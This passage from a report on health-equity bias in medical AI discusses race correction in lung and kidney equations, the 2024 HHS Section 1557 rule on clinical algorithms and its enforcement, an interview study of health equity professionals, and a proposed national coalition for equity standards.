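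The FDA could still use part of the idea by asking a company what its label measures, why the company chose it, and whether any group's access to care affects it. In the Optum case, an honest answer to the last question would have exposed the problem. With these answers, reviewers would know which outcome to use in subgroup testing. Shared records could make the answers easier to produce and check. *The Data Artifacts Glossary* (Gameiro, Woite and colleagues, 2025) presents a community-based repository of biases in health datasets, so that each team does not have to rediscover them.

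### Race correction in lung tests

Race correction means adjusting a clinical measurement or risk score according to the patient's recorded race. For example, a spirometer measures how much air a patient can blow out and how fast, and software compares the result with what is normal for a similar person. Until recently, the software automatically lowered the threshold for "normal" for Black and Asian patients, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

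Suppose a Black patient breathes out 3 litres, and the expected volume without race correction is 4 litres. The patient has 75 per cent of the expected volume, which a clinic with a cut-off of 80 per cent would call impaired. If the software reduces the expected volume by 15 per cent, to 3.4 litres, the same breath is 88 per cent of the expected volume and counts as normal. An AI tool trained on the corrected percentages will learn that this patient is healthy.

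Brems, Ferryman and colleagues (2022) discussed this practice in *Ethical Considerations Regarding the Use of Race in Pulmonary Function Testing*. In slides for a talk, *Mitigating Racial and Ethnic Bias in Clinical Algorithms*, Ferryman describes the ethical question as what patients and care teams would face if medicine kept or eliminated the correction.

Keeping the race correction can hide disease. It can also cost patients money. Mass General Brigham notes that race-based equations may have led to disability ratings and workers' compensation payments that were too low. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* reports that earlier research found race-adjusted equations predict clinical events and complications after surgery no better than race-neutral ones. The American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations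 in April 2023. Meredith McCormack, who co-wrote the 2022 article with Ferryman, also worked on the society's 2023 statement, *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* by Bhakta, Bime and colleagues.

*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, a study of 8,431 Black and white people, found that the new equations raised the share of Black people classified as having a restrictive impairment, in which the lungs hold too little air, from 26.8 to 37.5 per cent. They lowered the share among white people from 22.6 to 18 per cent. These figures do not measure how many of the new classifications are correct.

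Dropping the correction can also harm patients. Scientific American describes a study in which doctors reviewed hypothetical cases with either race-corrected or race-neutral results. With race-neutral results, the doctors were less likely to recommend a more invasive but more effective operation for lung tumours in Black patients. A lower score can therefore help a patient claim disability benefits but harm the same patient when a surgeon decides whether to operate.

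Some clinicians also object on biological grounds. Wallbanks (2026), in *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic*, accepts that lung equations have a racist history but asks whether medicine is ready to ignore variation related to ancestry. Cooper and Stanojevic (2026), in *Author Reply*, agree that shared genetic and environmental factors may explain some differences between populations, and that doctors need to re-examine decisions based on fixed thresholds. Re-examining those decisions seems the best answer to the surgery problem, because surgeons need evidence about which patients survive an operation at a given lung volume, and restoring the race correction would not provide it.

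The origins of the old equations fit Ferryman's argument. HCPLive (2026) reports the view that Black people's greater exposure to industrial pollution and hazardous work probably affected the early measurements behind the equations. If so, the software treated the effects of those exposures as normal for Black people's lungs.

But deleting race from a model does not delete this history from its training data. For this reason, Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence* that simply removing race is not enough. Ghassemi is similarly cautious in Ouyang (2023), *How an archaeological approach can help leverage biased data in AI*, saying that no single rule can decide whether a risk score should include self-reported race. Developers have to test the score both with and without race, and they need to know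 whether the input measurements already contain a correction.

### Equity in design

In June 2024 Ferryman gave a keynote talk to the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, whose members manage the software and data behind medical scans. She endorsed a federal call for "health equity by design", which asks developers to consider equity from the start. She said that audits of finished tools were important but that developers should not rely on them alone. AuntMinnie also reports that she urged the audience to help develop methods for evaluating bias, which the FDA had said it needed. The FDA has cleared more AI devices for imaging than for any other purpose, so this audience was well placed to help.

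The Optum case supports the emphasis on design, because a bad label is far easier to replace before hospitals have built their programmes around it. But the FDA usually judges products that companies have already designed. It could influence design choices by announcing in advance that it will ask about them, but funders and hospitals can intervene sooner, when they decide what to pay for. Even well-designed products still need postmarket monitoring.

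It is still an open question whether documents describing datasets and models, and the audits that follow, help patients. In her slides, Ferryman calls for studies of how they affect health equity and patients' outcomes.

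## Accountability for harm and community involvement, 2024 to 2026

When a medical AI tool harms patients, the FDA can act against the company that sells it. The hospital that used the tool may also have broken the law. Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal funds. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, issued a rule that applied this ban to clinical algorithms.

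### What the 2024 rule requires

The rule, HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), covers hospitals, clinics, insurers and other organisations that receive money from the department. HHS also began counting Medicare Part B payments, which cover visits to doctors, as federal funding, so any provider that takes Medicare payments has to comply, as the law firm DLA Piper (2024) explained.

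The rule applies to any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, including AI models, paper flowcharts for triage and insurers' software for judging whether a treatment is medically necessary. It excludes tools for billing, scheduling or staffing unless they affect clinical decisions. The rule can therefore cover software that the FDA does not review, such as a calculator of future cardiovascular risk.

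Since 5 July 2024 the rule has forbidden these organisations to discriminate through such tools. Since 1 May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' letter to the organisations, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), lists optional ways to comply. A hospital can read the research on a tool, ask the vendor about its inputs, train staff to override it, audit its results or tell patients about it. If the vendor will not answer, the hospital can test whether the output changes with the patient's recorded race.

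One of the office's examples is an older equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test and raises the result for Black patients. To use invented figures, suppose a clinic refers patients for a transplant when the estimate is 20 or below, and the equation adds 16 per cent for Black patients. If a white patient and a Black patient have the same test result, their estimates could be 18 and 21, and the clinic would refer only the white patient. To comply, the clinic can switch to a newer equation that does not adjust for race, or make sure Black patients get the referrals they would have had without the adjustment.

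The duty to look for risks has a gap because it depends on a tool's inputs. A model that predicted patients' needs from past spending alone would not use race, sex, age or disability as inputs, so the hospital would have no specific duty to investigate it, although the general ban would still apply. Yet spending was the source of bias in the Optum algorithm. The office seems to read the duty more broadly, since its examples include pulse oximeters, which can overestimate blood oxygen in patients of colour but have no setting for race.

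All these duties fall on the tools' users. A separate HHS rule sets requirements for developers of health software, and a hospital that builds its own model may have to follow both rules. When the Office for Civil Rights judges whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, it may consider what the developer disclosed and whether the hospital used the tool as intended. The hospital is still responsible for a product that the vendor may understand much better.

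### Enforcement in late 2026

Patients who suspect discrimination can complain to the Office for Civil Rights, which investigates. Section 1557 relies on the enforcement powers of four older civil rights laws, and violators can lose federal funds.

In May 2026 Ferryman and Kane doubted that the Trump administration would enforce Section 1557, citing large staff changes at HHS and the administration's view that diversity, equity and inclusion efforts are unlawful. A year earlier, the American College of Radiology had reported in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and reorganised itself before the May 2025 deadline, which made its intentions less clear.

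The administration says it enforces the law. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. In June 2026 HHS announced that it would not enforce those parts but would continue to enforce the protections for race, colour, national origin, age and disability, and the remaining protections for sex. The provisions on algorithms therefore still apply.

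But in July 2026 the department narrowed what it counts as racial discrimination under a related law, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It ended liability for "disparate impact", where a practice unintentionally harms one group more than another. HHS argued that the old regulations went beyond the statute and encouraged organisations to make decisions by race to avoid trouble. Paula Stannard, director of the Office for Civil Rights, said it would not pressure hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The office will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

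Sara Rosenbaum (2026), a professor of health law, had already criticised the Justice Department for making the same change to its own regulations. Rosenbaum argued that Title VI forbids "discrimination" without mentioning intent, and that the first regulations, written soon after Congress passed it, covered unintended effects too. Rosenbaum considers disparate impact a core feature of Section 1557 as well. LeadingAge, an association of providers of care for older people, notes that the HHS change applies only to Title VI. However, Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital could argue that the narrower meaning also applies to Section 1557.

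This dispute matters greatly for algorithms because a hospital that buys a flawed tool seldom intends harm. An investigator who has to prove intent would struggle with a case like Optum's, where the harm came from a poor choice of label. The kidney equation would be easier to challenge because it openly treats patients differently by race. Ferryman and Kane's doubt therefore looks strongest for tools that disadvantage a group by accident, which are also the tools Ferryman has written about most. Hospitals can still fix many of these tools without considering anyone's race. For instance, replacing cost with a measure of illness changes the label for every patient.

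### Hospitals that cannot afford to check

Ferryman and Kane also argue that Section 1557 could widen gaps between institutions. To comply, a hospital needs computer systems and experts who can monitor its tools for discrimination, and hospitals with little money may have neither.

The Office for Civil Rights partly addresses this concern by considering an organisation's size and resources. It expects more from a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than from a small provider. This makes a penalty less likely for the small provider, but its patients still get less protection from a bad tool.

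A small hospital may have too few cases as well as too little money. If it sees 30 cases a year from one patient group, it would need more than ten years to collect the roughly 310 required in the earlier example. It would have to pool its results with other hospitals or rely on someone else's tests. Olsen (2026) reported in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the health care sector had asked HHS for help with AI governance and with evaluating tools.

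Ferryman and Kane's argument is a good reason to pay for audits at poorer hospitals, but it only weakly supports dropping the rule. Without the rule, richer hospitals could still afford to check their tools, and poorer ones would have less reason to try.

### Layers of governance

Section 1557 is one of several controls that Ferryman described in a talk for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine. Her slides sort them into three layers. The last column of the table adds what each layer can generally require.

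| Layer | Ferryman's examples | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Research ethics boards, committees | Changes to a study before it starts; local tests before a hospital adopts a tool |
| State and federal law | Privacy laws, Section 1557, the FDA | Limits on the use of patient data; non-discrimination by users; evidence from manufacturers |
| Non-governmental bodies | World Health Organization, Coalition for Health AI | Nothing directly, but others can adopt their guidance |

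Each layer of oversight has a gap. Ethics boards review research, so they may never see a product that a hospital buys for routine care. A hospital committee can refuse any tool, but it depends on the hospital's money and expertise. Guidance from a non-governmental body has little force until an organization with power over hospitals, such as the Joint Commission, adopts it. The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals and has already written guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI.

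### Interviews with health equity professionals

Ferryman and Kane's arguments about Section 1557 come from the discussion section of their 2026 interview study. They wanted to know what people who already work on health disparities thought about AI policy, because earlier research had concentrated on patients, clinicians and researchers. They interviewed 22 such people, recruited through professional networks, online searches and introductions from other interviewees. The video interviews lasted 36 to 65 minutes and covered the people, institutions and circumstances that shape health AI policy. They stopped when new interviews added nothing significant, and sorted the answers into three themes: data, the need for many institutions to act, and money.

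Ten of the 22 participants held academic posts, six worked at minority health organisations, five at health care providers and one in private industry. Ferryman and Kane write that most participants were academics, but ten of 22 is only 45 per cent. They may have defined "academic" more loosely in the text, since at least one respondent at a health care provider also does research.

The study did not interview a sample of patients, so it cannot show what patients want. Seven respondents said they belonged to the communities they serve, and four of the six from minority health organisations had advocacy roles, but they spoke as professionals. Ferryman also recruited from her own network, so respondents' agreement with her earlier work is weak evidence that the work is right. She and Kane acknowledge that academics may have emphasised data more than other people would, and that those in Maryland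 and Virginia may favour cooperation with federal agencies because they live nearby.

#### What respondents said about data

Many respondents wanted more diverse data. One estimated that 99 per cent of the patients in a large collection of skin images were white and suggested warning labels for such datasets. Others thought that more diverse data would not be enough. A Black woman with a doctorate had found that her health record listed her as not having finished high school. Another respondent called race a "ghost in the machine", because so many other variables correlate with it that a model can infer it from data that does not record it. The input checks required by the 2024 rule can miss such a model.

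Respondents also asked who controls the data. One pointed out that insurers hold a lot of information about individuals and can build tools that serve their own financial interests. Another described data collection as potentially "extractive" and wanted communities to have some say over how institutions use data about them, and to be able to see that data without a paywall or technical obstacles. Others suggested adding data from caregivers or from across patients' lives, which might give a fuller picture but would mean collecting more private information.

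Ferryman and Kane conclude that synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) could add diversity to a dataset, but would address only some of respondents' objections if the same institutions generated and controlled it.

#### What respondents wanted institutions to do

Respondents wanted several institutions to use powers they already have:

- The National Institutes of Health could fund work on disparities for longer, since two-year projects are too short, and include small research institutes.
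- The FDA could use clinical trials to measure how AI tools affect health equity.
- The Joint Commission could consider equity in AI when it accredits hospitals.
- Medicare and Medicaid could use their influence as payers to push developers towards equity.
- The Justice Department could investigate whether medical tools violate civil rights.

The call for clinical trials addresses the shortage of outcome studies that Lunde found. Trials are slow and expensive, and one large enough to compare outcomes between groups would cost even more. Accreditation could be quicker because hospitals already go through it. The hope for the Justice Department has weakened because the department removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations in December 2025 (Department of Justice, 2025).

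Two respondents wanted patients and community members to help design research and policy on health AI. They argued that a tool that works still needs patients' trust. Another respondent warned that hospital executives often write the policies that frontline doctors and nurses must understand and apply.

#### Money and dissent

Some respondents expected AI to save money. One described a provider that takes on the 10% of a health plan's patients with the most complex needs, pays for social support as well as medical care, and uses an AI tool to measure which help works. Another warned that under such schemes, a hospital that manages with less money may never get the funding it lacks. Others wanted companies to advertise fair tools as better products.

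One respondent feared that regulation would raise prices. Another, also worried about cost, said that hospitals may be able to buy a tool but struggle to maintain it. A third expected companies to resist equity rules because proving that a tool is fair could mean revealing how it works.

A few respondents doubted the value of health AI itself. One questioned whether it was "solving real problems". Another doubted that it could do much about health inequities, because so much happens to people before they reach a clinic. Some thought that AI drew attention away from people who had worked on health equity for years. These objections are a good reason to compare a particular tool with other uses of the money, though they cannot show that the tool is useless.

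### Ethical sourcing and community access

Respondents' complaints about control of data concern the stage before anyone trains a model. *Ethical sourcing in the context of health data supply chain management* (Nebeker, Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues, 2025), which Ferryman co-authored, addressed that stage. In 2022, the National Institutes of Health had started Bridge2AI, a programme to build four health data collections for AI, including intensive care records, eye scans and voice recordings. It wanted the data to be "ethically sourced" but had not defined the term. Nebeker and colleagues looked for a definition in manufacturing, where concern about sweatshops and child labour had made ethical sourcing familiar.

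They follow data through seven steps of a supply chain. For a collection of eye scans, the organisers would:

1. ask whether anyone needs the collection and what harm it might do, and consult patients;
2. design the storage and the rules for using it;
3. recruit participants and obtain their consent;
4. clean the scans and put them in a common format;
5. check for errors and bias;
6. release the data to approved users;
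7. keep the collection accurate and up to date.

Community representatives take part in governance from the planning stage, and a committee later decides who gets access. The organisers also record where the data came from, which would help anyone who wants to study the data as artifacts.

Nebeker and colleagues warn about "ethics washing", in which an organisation adopts the language of ethics without changing what it does. Their framework does not rule this out. It gives community representatives a role but no veto, and it does not settle how to revoke a user's access or whether companies should get the same access as universities. The framework is also conceptual and does not extend to model training, so there is no evidence yet that data gathered this way lead to fairer tools.

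Community access can conflict with privacy. Suppose a neighbourhood group wants a hospital's asthma records for its area. If only four children there have severe asthma, their neighbours might recognise them even if the records omit names. The hospital could instead provide totals for a larger area or let trained community members analyse the records in a secure system, though either option would cost it money.

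### The proposed coalition

Ferryman and Kane's main recommendation is a national coalition on health equity standards for AI. The proposal is their own, though it builds on what respondents said. Its members would include developers, health systems, public health practitioners, health equity scholars and groups that represent clinicians, patients and caregivers. Hospitals could share what they learn from existing methods, such as the Health AI Partnership's framework for deciding whether to adopt a tool. The coalition would also help communities obtain and interpret health data.

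More ambitiously, the coalition could set standards of evidence, certify tools that reduce disparities or give marginalised groups better opportunities for good health, and lobby for state and federal money to upgrade technology in poorer facilities. Commercial users would pay licence fees for the coalition's resources, and everyone else would use them free.

The coalition would have no legal power, so a company could still sell a tool that had been refused a certificate. A certificate would matter only if hospitals required it when buying tools, the Joint Commission considered it in accreditation, or Medicare tied payments to it. The coalition would also have to decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable, which Ferryman's earlier work leaves open. Its members would probably disagree, since a strict limit could keep a developer's product off the certified list and a loose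 one could leave patients with a worse tool.

Pooling resources is the most convincing part of the proposal. Twenty small hospitals with 30 cases a year each could together collect 310 cases in about six months if they used the same tool and recorded its results the same way. Pooling would help even if the coalition never certified anything.

The fees are a risk to the coalition's independence. Companies would pay for access to resources, which is safer than paying for a certificate, but the coalition would still lose income if dissatisfied companies left. As members, developers would also help write the standards for their own products. One of the study's respondents distrusted corporate influence on government and communities, and could reasonably distrust this arrangement too.

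As safeguards, the coalition could charge all companies of the same size the same fee, whatever their test results, and bar developers from voting on certificates. It could seek grants so that it would survive if any group of companies left. It could also publish the results for every tool it tests, including those that fail, so that outsiders could check whether paying companies get better results than others.
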